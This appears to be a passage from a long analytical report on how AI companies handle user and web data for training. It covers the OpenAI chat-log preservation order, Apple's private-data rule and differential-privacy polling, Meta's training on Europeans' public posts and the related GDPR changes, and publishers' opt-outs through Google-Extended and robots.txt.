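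The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Turning off training did not exempt consumers, since the order applied to the data OpenAI stored, regardless of how it used that data.

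The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides, which Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, so a chat that a user deleted that June might still have been stored in December.

The publishers also asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted that number. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers had a reasonable argument for seeing the irrelevant chats too, because they need them to estimate how often ChatGPT copies news articles. Users' privacy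 depends on how well OpenAI removed the identifying details.

The sample came from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had them because it normally keeps consumer chats until users delete them. A company's ordinary storage policy can therefore expose millions of conversations in a lawsuit, even without a preservation order.

Anthropic's 30-day rule carried a similar risk for businesses because it made an exception for data that the law requires the company to keep. The duty to preserve new ChatGPT logs lasted 136 days. If a court had imposed a duty of that length on Anthropic, a bank that normally had 30 days of prompts on Anthropic's servers could have had 166 days of them there.

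Moving the records to the customer's cloud account reduces this risk but may not remove it. In US federal courts, one side can demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". An AI company with no copy has a good argument that it lacks all three, but a plaintiff could reply that a company whose software reads the records every day has some control over them. As of August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed the question. The customer also takes on a new risk. Under the old form of zero retention, the AI company kept no record of what a bank's staff had asked, and the bank may not have kept one either. The new systems store a record in the bank's own account, and anyone who sues the bank can ask for it.

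## Apple's refusal to train on private user data

Apple promises anyone with a recent iPhone nearly the same privacy that banks wanted from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, runs smaller models on the device and sends harder requests to servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. If so, Apple can't train on those requests, read them later or hand them to a court.

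### What the rule covers

Apple says in *Datasets used for Apple's generative AI systems and services* (2026) that it does not train its foundation models, the general models behind its features, on users' private personal data or interactions. It trains them on public web pages, licensed and purchased data, open-source datasets, material from user studies, and synthetic data. Its crawler, Applebot, follows robots.txt and does not crawl pages behind a login or paywall. The document is dated 1 January 2026, the day California's disclosure law took effect.

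Apple's refusal covers only private data, so Applebot can still collect what an Apple customer posts publicly. Apple filters out some kinds of personal information, such as credit card numbers, but a blog post about the writer's illness could get through. People can ask Apple not to use such pages for training.

Apple says it has the rule because privacy is "a fundamental human right". The rule also suits its business, since Apple makes much of its money from devices and advertises them as private. That advertising may make it easier for the FTC to hold Apple to the rule.

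### Polling devices about their emails

The rule leaves Apple with a practical problem. To summarise emails well, a model needs examples that resemble real emails, and people rarely publish theirs. In April 2025 Apple described a substitute in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. It works as follows:

1. Apple generates a large set of synthetic messages on many topics without looking at anyone's email. One example is an invitation to play tennis the next morning.
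2. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as language, topic and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
5. The device reports its choice with some random noise added, and Apple counts the reports to find the most popular messages.
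6. Apple uses the winners for training or testing, or writes variations on them, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and runs another round.

Apple uses a simpler version of this method for Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from a description. Apple asks devices whether they have seen a particular phrase, and the devices sometimes answer at random.

No email leaves the device, so the method is consistent with Apple's rule. But users' emails influence the models indirectly, because they determine which synthetic messages Apple trains on.

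### How noise protects one person

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. When each device adds its own noise, the definition is:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here M is the procedure that produces the device's report, x and x′ are any two sets of data the device might hold, and y is any report it might send. The formula means that no report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one set of data as under another. A report reveals less about the device's data when ε (epsilon) is smaller.

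Randomized response, a technique that survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions, is the simplest example. Suppose Apple asks a device whether the tennis message was the closest match. The device flips a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it flips again to choose yes or no. A device whose true answer is yes says yes 75 percent of the time, and one whose true answer is no says yes 25 percent of the time. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

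If the true answer is yes for 10 percent of devices, 30 percent will report yes (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). Only a quarter of those reports come from devices whose true answer is yes (0.075 / 0.30), so a yes from one person's phone is weak evidence about that person's email.

Apple can still estimate the true overall share. If q is the share of yes reports, the estimate is (q − 0.25) / 0.5, which gives 10 percent when q is 30 percent. With 100 devices, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a true share of 10 percent could easily produce an estimate of 1 or 19 percent. With 10,000 devices, the noise in individual reports largely cancels out and the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

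Apple's real system offers devices many possible answers, so its numbers will differ from those in the example. Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people use it, but its post does not give ε or the frequency with which it polls each device. Outsiders need both figures to calculate how strong Apple's guarantee is, because repeated questions weaken the protection. In the example, two independently randomized answers to the same question allow a ratio of up to 9, and ten allow one of about 59,000.

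### What the counts leave out

Apple presents its inability to discover rare prompts as a privacy guarantee, but that inability is a serious limitation for safety researchers because dangerous failures are often rare.

Suppose a fault affects one device in 100,000, and Apple uses the coin-flip method to collect reports on it from a million devices. About 10 of them have the fault, but the standard error of the estimated count is about 870. Apple would need reports from about 30 billion devices, several for every person on Earth, for the true rate to be twice the standard error.

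Apple also has to anticipate the topics it wants to learn about. A device chooses the closest of the synthetic messages it receives, even if none is much like its owner's email. If Apple generated no messages about custody disputes, a device full of emails about them would choose something else, and the totals might not show that anything was missing. OpenAI's audit of replayed chats, by contrast, could find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.

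The email method also reveals more about what people write than about how the model handles it. The tennis message might win because many people arrange sports by email, but the votes would not show whether Apple's summaries got the time of the match wrong. The votes also don't contain whole conversations, which OpenAI needed to forecast how a new model would behave. Apple can test its models on the synthetic emails, and it has human graders and red teams, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can find faults, but they are less useful for estimating how common the faults are among real users.

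Even the common patterns come only from people who share analytics, and those who decline may write different emails.

### How Apple's models compared

Apple introduced two models in 2025, a compact one for devices, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and a larger one for its servers. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company's technical report, both matched or surpassed open models of comparable size. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called the results of human evaluations mixed.

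MultiLingual reported that Apple's server model was competitive with Meta's Llama 4 Scout but behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. The Decoder concluded that Apple was still catching up with OpenAI and Google.

In June 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of models, five in all, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Graders preferred the new main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the old one on 8.7 percent. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6 and 23.3 percent. These are large gains, but Apple's own graders measured them, and only against Apple's earlier models, so they don't show whether Apple caught up with other companies.

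### Did the privacy rule cause the lag?

MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) linked Apple's AI problems to its focus on privacy, which the article said had made it hard to collect enough training data. Apple probably had enough text in general, since The Decoder reported that its web crawler, Applebot, had collected hundreds of billions of pages. More plausibly, it lacked particular kinds of text, because web pages include few text messages or work emails and almost no records of people correcting Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Refusing to train on private user data may therefore have hurt summaries and Siri more than general knowledge or mathematics.

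Anthropic's history is evidence against a larger effect. Its models already competed with OpenAI's before 2025, when it stopped requiring users to opt in to having their chats used for training. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic did have some real chats, but it shows that a company could build leading models without training on most of its users' conversations.

Hardware explains part of the gap. At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes, while one with 20 billion takes up 10, more than the working memory of many phones. Apple's new 20-billion-parameter device model is therefore kept in flash storage, and only the parts it needs are loaded, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. A model on a phone would trail the largest server models whatever its training data. Apple's 2025 models did well against others of their size, which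 also suggests that size mattered more than the privacy rule. However, Apple's server model also trailed GPT-4o, and phone memory can't explain that gap.

Apple's privacy rule stayed the same when its models improved in 2026, so something else must account for the improvement. Computing power might explain it. Apple says it "significantly scaled" pretraining for the 2026 models, using Google's TPU chips, and expanded post-training. The effect of staffing is harder to assess. Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation models team, left for Meta in July 2025, but Apple had already announced that year's models, so his departure can't explain their weaknesses. AFP pointed to Apple's slower, more cautious strategy in *Apple bets on AI again* (2026), carried by Gulf News.

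Apple did not make the 2026 improvement alone, so it is weaker evidence that the rule did little to limit its models. King and colleagues found that Google trained on its own users' chats by default in 2025. If Apple's new models learned from Google's, Apple may have indirectly gained some of the benefit of user data.

### What Google supplied

*Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that Apple developed its new models with Google using the technologies behind Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model, but Apple calls all five models Apple Foundation Models.

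Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none" and that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reported that Siri also does not use the Gemini app, Google Search or the systems that serve Google's own customers.

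These statements mostly concern whether Apple users' data reaches Google. Apple's most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, but Apple says it extended Private Cloud Compute to them with the same guarantees. Federighi also said that outside researchers can keep checking the system. They could detect a server that stores requests, but they can't tell from inspecting a server what data its model was trained on.

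Data from Google's users can also reach Apple's models. MacStories guessed in *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* (2026) that Apple had used distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Apple has not confirmed this. If it did, the new models may have picked up patterns that Gemini learned from its users' chats, including those of iPhone owners who use the Gemini app. No such transfer took place if Google supplied only chips, software and training methods.

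Apple's promise could be true in either case, because it covers only "our users'" data. In its June post, Apple repeats the promise but does not discuss what data Google's models were trained on. Customers who like the rule because it keeps their own requests private are unaffected, but those who object to AI companies training on anybody's private chats would now also need to ask Google what data it used.

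The agreement also makes Apple more dependent on a rival. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) argued that the agreement gives Google leverage. If Apple needs Google's next generation of models, it may have little power to insist on limits to Google's training data.

### Lawsuits over books and videos

The rule does not protect authors who say Apple copied their books. Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in September 2025, claiming it had trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset*, 2025). Two professors sued a month later and also accused Apple of training on e-books sold through its own books app (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors*, 2025). The court has combined these suits with a third.

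In its answer of March 2026, Apple argued that its training was fair use. It admitted that it trained OpenELM, a set of research models, on the "Books" part of the public dataset RedPajama, and that RedPajama included a dataset sometimes known as Books3. Apple stressed that OpenELM was non-commercial and not part of Apple Intelligence. For its commercial models, it admitted only that some of the training datasets contained books or parts of books. The parties still dispute whether that text came from pirated copies.

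Website owners may also have had limited choice about whether Apple trained on their pages. Applebot began crawling in about 2015 and also gathers pages for Siri and Spotlight, Apple's search tool, so many publishers had probably allowed it for the sake of search. Apple let publishers opt out of training only from about June 2024, and it had finished training its first Apple Intelligence models by 29 July. Publishers therefore had two months at most to keep their pages out of those models.

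The authors amended their complaint in November 2026 to allege that Apple began scanning printed books in 2025 under the name Project Borders, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). They say Apple expanded the project after finding it cheaper to buy and scan books than to license e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training in US*. A judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's scanning of purchased books was fair use, so this allegation may be less dangerous to Apple than the piracy allegation.

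The authors suing Apple want damages and the destruction of any infringing models, according to *Apple Intelligence*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms representing them. Destroying the models would cost Apple far more than leaving out the books would have. The court will not hear arguments until December 2027 on whether to decide the case without a trial.

Apple faces other claims over scraped and copied works. YouTube creators accuse it of scraping millions of videos, but Apple says they sued under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Apple and five AI developers together, and Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge told them to bring separate cases. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright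 Infringement* reports that a shareholder has sued Apple's executives and directors, alleging that they knowingly used copyrighted material despite the risk of lawsuits.

Apple's privacy rule probably didn't cause these disputes, since companies that train on chats face similar ones. But the rule may limit what the plaintiffs can obtain. The New York Times got 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, but if Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes, Apple has no comparable archive to hand over.

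## Meta and the public posts of Europeans

Apple's promise covers only private data, so its crawler can still collect what people publish. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also says it keeps private messages out of training, but it has an enormous supply of public posts on its own sites. From the start, it trained its language models on public posts from other regions, but it left out posts from the European Union until 27 May 2025. Few changes to training data have such a clear date, so this one offers a chance to study how a region's text affects a model.

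### A year's delay

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, that it planned to train on public content from adults across the EU, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Writing for Meta, Fratta (2024) reported in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that the company had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan, starting on 22 May. That is more than two for every person on the continent, though it doesn't show how many people read them. Each notification linked to an objection form.

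In early June the Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national regulators about the plan, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta announced a pause on 14 June and said it was disappointed by a request from the Irish regulator, which was acting for its counterparts across Europe. The law firm Freshfields, in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), called the pause voluntary. Both descriptions fit the regulator's account, in which it raised concerns and Meta then told it of the pause.

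The regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion in September 2024 and in December received the one that explained the three-step test for legitimate interests. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), which announced the new start date, said the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates the opinion's support for Meta. The Irish regulator described the opinion as general criteria for authorities to apply, and then recommended further changes to Meta's plan.

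According to the Data Protection Commission, Meta's improvements included:

- updated notices, with specific notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and throughout Europe
- a longer notice period, and information on how to switch all published posts from public to private
- updated measures to remove identifying details, filter the datasets and filter the model's output
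- updated risk assessments, including Meta's written case for relying on legitimate interests

So the delay helped users, mostly by giving them more time and an easier way to opt out. It is harder to tell how much the filters protect them. The regulator required Meta to evaluate its safeguards in a report due in October 2025, but the regulator's statement doesn't mention any requirement to show that the posts had improved the models.

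Meta also complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If so, Meta gave its regulator advance notice and waited a year, while its rivals kept the benefit of the training they had already done. That gives other companies less reason to consult a regulator first. However, the regulator said it had dealt with many leading AI companies and that several had added safeguards before launching in the EU, so Meta was not the only one to face questions.

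### What stayed out

Meta excludes from training private posts, public posts from the accounts of under-18s, and the posts of people who object. It also excludes private messages with friends and family, but in March 2026 it spelled out that it may train on messages that someone in the chat chooses to share with its AI features. A person who asks Meta's assistant to settle an argument in a group chat may therefore give Meta their friends' messages to train on without the friends' consent.

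The exclusions for minors and objectors apply only to their own accounts, which leaves a similar gap. They don't cover a mother's public post about her son's exam results, or another user's public comment that names a neighbour who has objected.

Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025), a notice on the Icelandic government's website, warned users that the training would cover existing as well as new content and that they should object quickly. Objections work best before training starts. Meta promised in 2024 that a form submitted before training began would keep a person's data out of that round and all later ones. People can still object at any time, but a late objection does not by itself remove what a finished model has learned.

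Meta trains its models on Europeans' public posts and on the questions they ask Meta AI, its chatbot. Unlike the posts, these conversations can show Meta how its model responds to people.

### Would the models misread Europeans?

Meta argued that a model trained without the posts would not properly understand European languages, cultures or popular topics. In June 2024, Fratta wrote that without local information Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. In 2025, Meta said the model also needed the posts to understand dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the different ways in which countries use humour and sarcasm.

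But Meta launched the chatbot in Europe in March 2025, more than two months before it began training on Europeans' public posts. Meta called the launch successful and described it as a first step. The chatbot may well have been clumsy in some languages, but Meta evidently didn't need the posts to build a product it was willing to release.

A weaker version of the argument is plausible. Formal web pages contain little of the slang and dialect that people use with friends. In the music experiments in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a small share of specialised text was better than none, and the same could be true of slang, dialect and local humour.

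The benefit of training on Europeans' posts probably varies a lot between languages. Meta was already training on posts from other regions, and if those included Mexico and Brazil, its models could learn Spanish and Portuguese from them. It had no comparable substitute for posts in Finnish or Estonian, which few people speak outside Europe. Even in Spanish, a model would learn little about a local election in Seville from Mexican posts.

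Neither of Meta's announcements reports a measurement of any of this. Comparing its models before and after May 2025 would not be enough, because new models also improve through better methods and more computing power. A fairer estimate would subtract the improvement in a language whose posts Meta had used all along:

effect ≈ (E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here E is the score in a European language, C is the score in the comparison language, and 0 and 1 mark the models before and after the change. Suppose a model's score on a test of sarcasm rises from 60 to 72 in Finnish and from 75 to 83 in the comparison language. The estimated effect of the posts is 12 − 8, or 4 points, a third of the raw gain. This estimate could still be too high, since a language that starts with a lower score has more room to improve. Meta could get a much more reliable estimate by training two small models that differ only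 in whether their training data includes the posts, but outsiders can't run that experiment without Meta's data.

Meta did not base its case on safety, but the posts could affect it. Informal posts might help a model recognise hate speech, including slurs in regional slang, in languages with little other text. They are less likely to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, which models mostly learn to do in post-training. A model that understands a dialect better might even give more useful help to someone who asks in that dialect how to make a weapon. The posts also contain hate speech, so their effect depends on how Meta filters them. To measure that effect, a tester would have to give the model the same harmful requests in each language, and separately compare its hate speech judgements with those of native speakers.

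The delay also had a drawback for safety. Meta held back the chatbot as well as the training, so it had no production traffic from an EU launch to learn from until March 2025.

### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start. It applied the three steps of the legitimate interests test in order.

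Meta had a commercial interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant. The court accepted this interest as legitimate because it was real and Meta had described it clearly. The court also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which acknowledges that developers need very large amounts of data to train such models.

The second step, necessity, depended on whether Meta could have achieved the same goal by less intrusive means. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, Meta credibly showed that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that none was equally suitable. The court considered broad datasets from the EU essential for an AI system that suits European languages and cultures. The ruling therefore rests partly on the claim about capability that Meta's announcements didn't support with figures. A method like Apple's synthetic emails would probably not have helped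 Meta discover new slang, since Apple can only ask devices about things it has already anticipated.

On the final step, the court weighed Meta's interest against the rights of its users. It gave weight to several facts:

- The posts were already public, so a model that repeated one would do less harm than a model that leaked a secret.
- Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers.
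- An average user could object without technical difficulty, and had six weeks after the notification to decide.
- Users could expect this use of anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the date on which, by Taylor Wessing's account, Facebook told them of its plans.

Someone who wrote a public comment in 2012 had no reason to expect that it would help train a chatbot, and the chance to object helps only if they still see Meta's notifications. The court nevertheless found that users' rights did not override Meta's interest.

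The court also suggested that a company may not need to be as explicit when it trains a model to improve the product that collected the data, because users are more likely to expect that. Meta, however, was planning a separate product. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have an easier case for using Claude chats to improve Claude, though chats, unlike public posts, are private.

Article 9 of the GDPR normally forbids companies from processing data about health, religion, political opinions and similar subjects. It makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, which the court applied to users' own posts. The exception does not cover a user's post about a friend's illness. For such posts, the court drew on an earlier European ruling on search engines and held that Article 9 did not apply, because Meta was looking for general patterns and not targeting individuals.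 The person concerned has to ask for removal, which is a lot to expect of someone who may not know the post exists.

The consumer association also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. The court rejected this argument because Meta mixed Facebook and Instagram posts in bulk without linking those that belonged to the same person.

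Freshfields called the decision a landmark and expects courts elsewhere to follow it. The firm plainly welcomes the result, and its enthusiasm warrants some caution. The court ruled in injunction proceedings, where the legal standards differ from those of a full trial, and its judgment concerned public posts and the particular safeguards Meta had adopted.

A company without a social network has to get posts from other people's websites, which makes it harder to notify the people who wrote them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted for consultation in July, apply the same three steps to that situation. They suggest that developers consider synthetic data before collecting anything and avoid websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. The draft does not cover a platform's use of its own users' posts, so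 it does not change Meta's position.

### The amendment on AI training

EU lawmakers may soon write the central point of the Cologne ruling into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to show that the processing is necessary and pass the balancing test. *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, from dig.watch, lists data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object among the safeguards.

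The proposal then went to the Council, where member state governments negotiate. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they rejected the new article in a compromise text in April 2026. Five weeks later, a new text of 21 May again suggested that AI developers could rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026).

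By September the clause had been renumbered 88bis and contained fewer protections. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, objected that a leaked draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its provisions on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The unions feared that companies selling software to schools would train on pupils' records. The general balancing test specifically mentions children's interests, but the unions thought it too vague to protect pupils equally in every country.

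Governments also disagreed. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR does not single out particular technologies and should not begin doing so with AI. A right to object returned in an early October draft after several countries lobbied for it.

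The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises the main provisions on AI:

- A company may process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), the existing clause, so it needs no consent.
- The balancing test still applies, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).
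- Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.
- Sensitive data, such as health data, may be present only incidentally. A company that finds it must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The word "incidentally" could cause trouble because Meta knows in advance that any large collection of Facebook posts will mention illnesses and religious beliefs. Regulators would have to decide whether data that is certain to be present can count as incidental.

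noyb's *AI* (2026) condemned the text as "digital expropriation" and warned that AI processing would automatically become lawful. That overstates the change if the balancing test survives, as KIberblick's summary indicates. A narrower objection from noyb is more persuasive. The safeguards that the Council added refer to duties that companies already have under the GDPR, so they give people nothing new. The right to object is also weaker than the one the Commission proposed. noyb describes Article 21 as an opt-out in specific cases, whereas the Commission's version was unconditional. Meta says it honours every objection form, but a company that followed only the Council's text might be able to refuse some.

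The clause would also apply well beyond the facts of the Cologne case, where the court relied on the posts being public and on Meta having notified people in advance. noyb points out that the Council's clause covers data of any age, including old chats and data about people who have never been an AI company's customers. The age and privacy of the data should still count in the balancing test, but a company would start with a law that names AI development as a legitimate purpose, which may make it harder for the other side to win.

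Supporters and critics disagree about who would gain. Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the package, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Schrems replies that the largest American companies hold most of the data and have the money to exploit it. Meta's case partly supports Schrems, since a European start-up has no archive of Facebook posts to train on, whatever the law permits. Marina Kaljurand, the other lead member, said in the autumn that she would accept no compromises on data protection.

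Opposition extends beyond campaigners. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but most respondents were opposed even though their employers might benefit from looser rules.

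*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb names Germany as a supporter of the change on AI. The German government's known complaints concerned other matters, including cookies and trade secrets, and it had pushed to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether, so it was hardly voting for stricter privacy.

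The amendment is not yet law. Salla and Kaljurand must work through more than 1,500 proposed changes, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission until it has done so, and any line of the text may change in those negotiations. EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), but this one will miss that date. For now, Meta's training in Europe depends on the existing GDPR, and a court in another member state could still rule differently from the Cologne court on the same posts.

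## Google's opt-out for publishers

Google trains on websites that other people run, and since September 2023 it has let their owners opt out through Google-Extended. A publisher blocks Google-Extended in the site's robots.txt file, and Google stops using the site's pages to improve Gemini, its main family of AI models, and Vertex AI, the service through which other companies build on Gemini. Meta, by contrast, could notify the people whose posts it wanted to use, because they had accounts with it.

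Publishers needed a special setting because Google's main crawler, Googlebot, copies pages for both search and AI. A site can block OpenAI's GPTBot without losing its place in Google's results, but blocking Googlebot risks removing the site from them. The setting, called Google-Extended, lets Googlebot copy the page but limits what Google may do with the copy.

In April 2025, Google (2025) told a UK parliamentary committee that the Google-Extended setting does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in search. It gave the example of The Guardian, which uses the setting and still appears in results. The company also wrote that any web publisher could use the setting "to opt out of model training". A month later, a Google executive testified that the opt-out did not cover the company's search division.

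### The testimony of May 2025

In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the AI lab whose work the opt-out covered, testified at a May 2025 hearing on how to restore competition. According to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a government lawyer asked him whether the search division, once it had a Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied.

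The search division makes AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary links, so the opt-out did not cover them. Publishers were more worried about this AI product than any other because they say it reduces their visitors and revenue.

The lawyer then produced an internal document dated 26 August 2024 showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed 50 percent of the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

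Bloomberg's report does not specify what the 160 billion tokens covered. They were probably not all of Gemini's training text, since large developers train on trillions of tokens. The loss was far greater than the 5 percent that Longpre and colleagues found for C4, perhaps because the 160 billion tokens came from a selected collection with a lot of news and other professional writing, whose publishers often opt out. The figure is good evidence that opt-outs removed a large part of one collection, but it does not show that Gemini lost half its training data.

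Collins confirmed in his testimony only that the search division was able to train on the pages, and he did not know how much extra data it had. Some headlines went further, including The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, which presented the practice as a fact.

Google also has data that publishers' opt-outs don't affect. The 2024 document listed YouTube videos and records of users' search sessions as material that could improve Google's models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had wondered in a comment how much a model would gain from search data, including rankings. Collins was not aware of Google having built such a model.

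### Which news sites block AI crawlers

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that reliable news outlets block GPTBot far more often than unreliable ones, which would raise the share of misinformation in the text that remains available. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) looked for the same gap across many AI crawlers and over time. They selected 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets by hand. They then checked each site's robots.txt file for rules about 63 AI crawlers and similar agents, including Google-Extended.

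Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no file at all. When all working sites are counted, including those without a valid file, the shares were about 58 and 7 percent.

The researchers used the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, to reconstruct six snapshots between September 2023 and May 2025. The share of reputable sites that blocked at least one crawler rose from 23 percent to 50 percent in the first four months, then more slowly to nearly 60 percent. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. In the last snapshot, 43.7 percent of reputable sites disallowed Google-Extended and 52.5 percent disallowed GPTBot. Some publishers may have worried about their search ranking despite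 Google's assurances, but the researchers did not ask them.

Suppose a collection takes 90 percent of its news text from reputable sites and 10 percent from misinformation sites, and that blocking is unrelated to a site's size. If Google dropped every site that disallowed Google-Extended in May 2025, it would lose 43.7 percent of the reputable text and 3.1 percent of the misinformation text. Misinformation would then make up about 16 percent of what remained. Filtering out unreliable sites could lower that share but would not recover the lost reputable text.

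The robots.txt figures may overstate how open misinformation sites are. Some servers refuse any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, whatever their robots.txt file allows. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Publishers can't block Gemini alone this way, because refusing Googlebot would also keep their pages out of search.

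Popularity does not fully explain the gap either. The two groups blocked at similar rates among roughly the 10,000 most popular websites, but their rates differed among less popular sites. The ratings depend on human judgement, and they mostly cover English-language outlets, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured what websites make available to AI companies. They did not check whether crawlers obeyed the rules, examine any company's training data or test a model's answers, so their results can't show that opt-outs have made chatbots less accurate. Researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the restricted text to find that out.

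### Who sets the opt-out

A line in a site's robots.txt often comes from the company that hosts the site or supplies its software, though it looks like the owner's decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million working sites from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, checking whether their robots.txt files were identical to the standard templates of website platforms.

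Few sites opted out of AI training, with rates ranging from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries.

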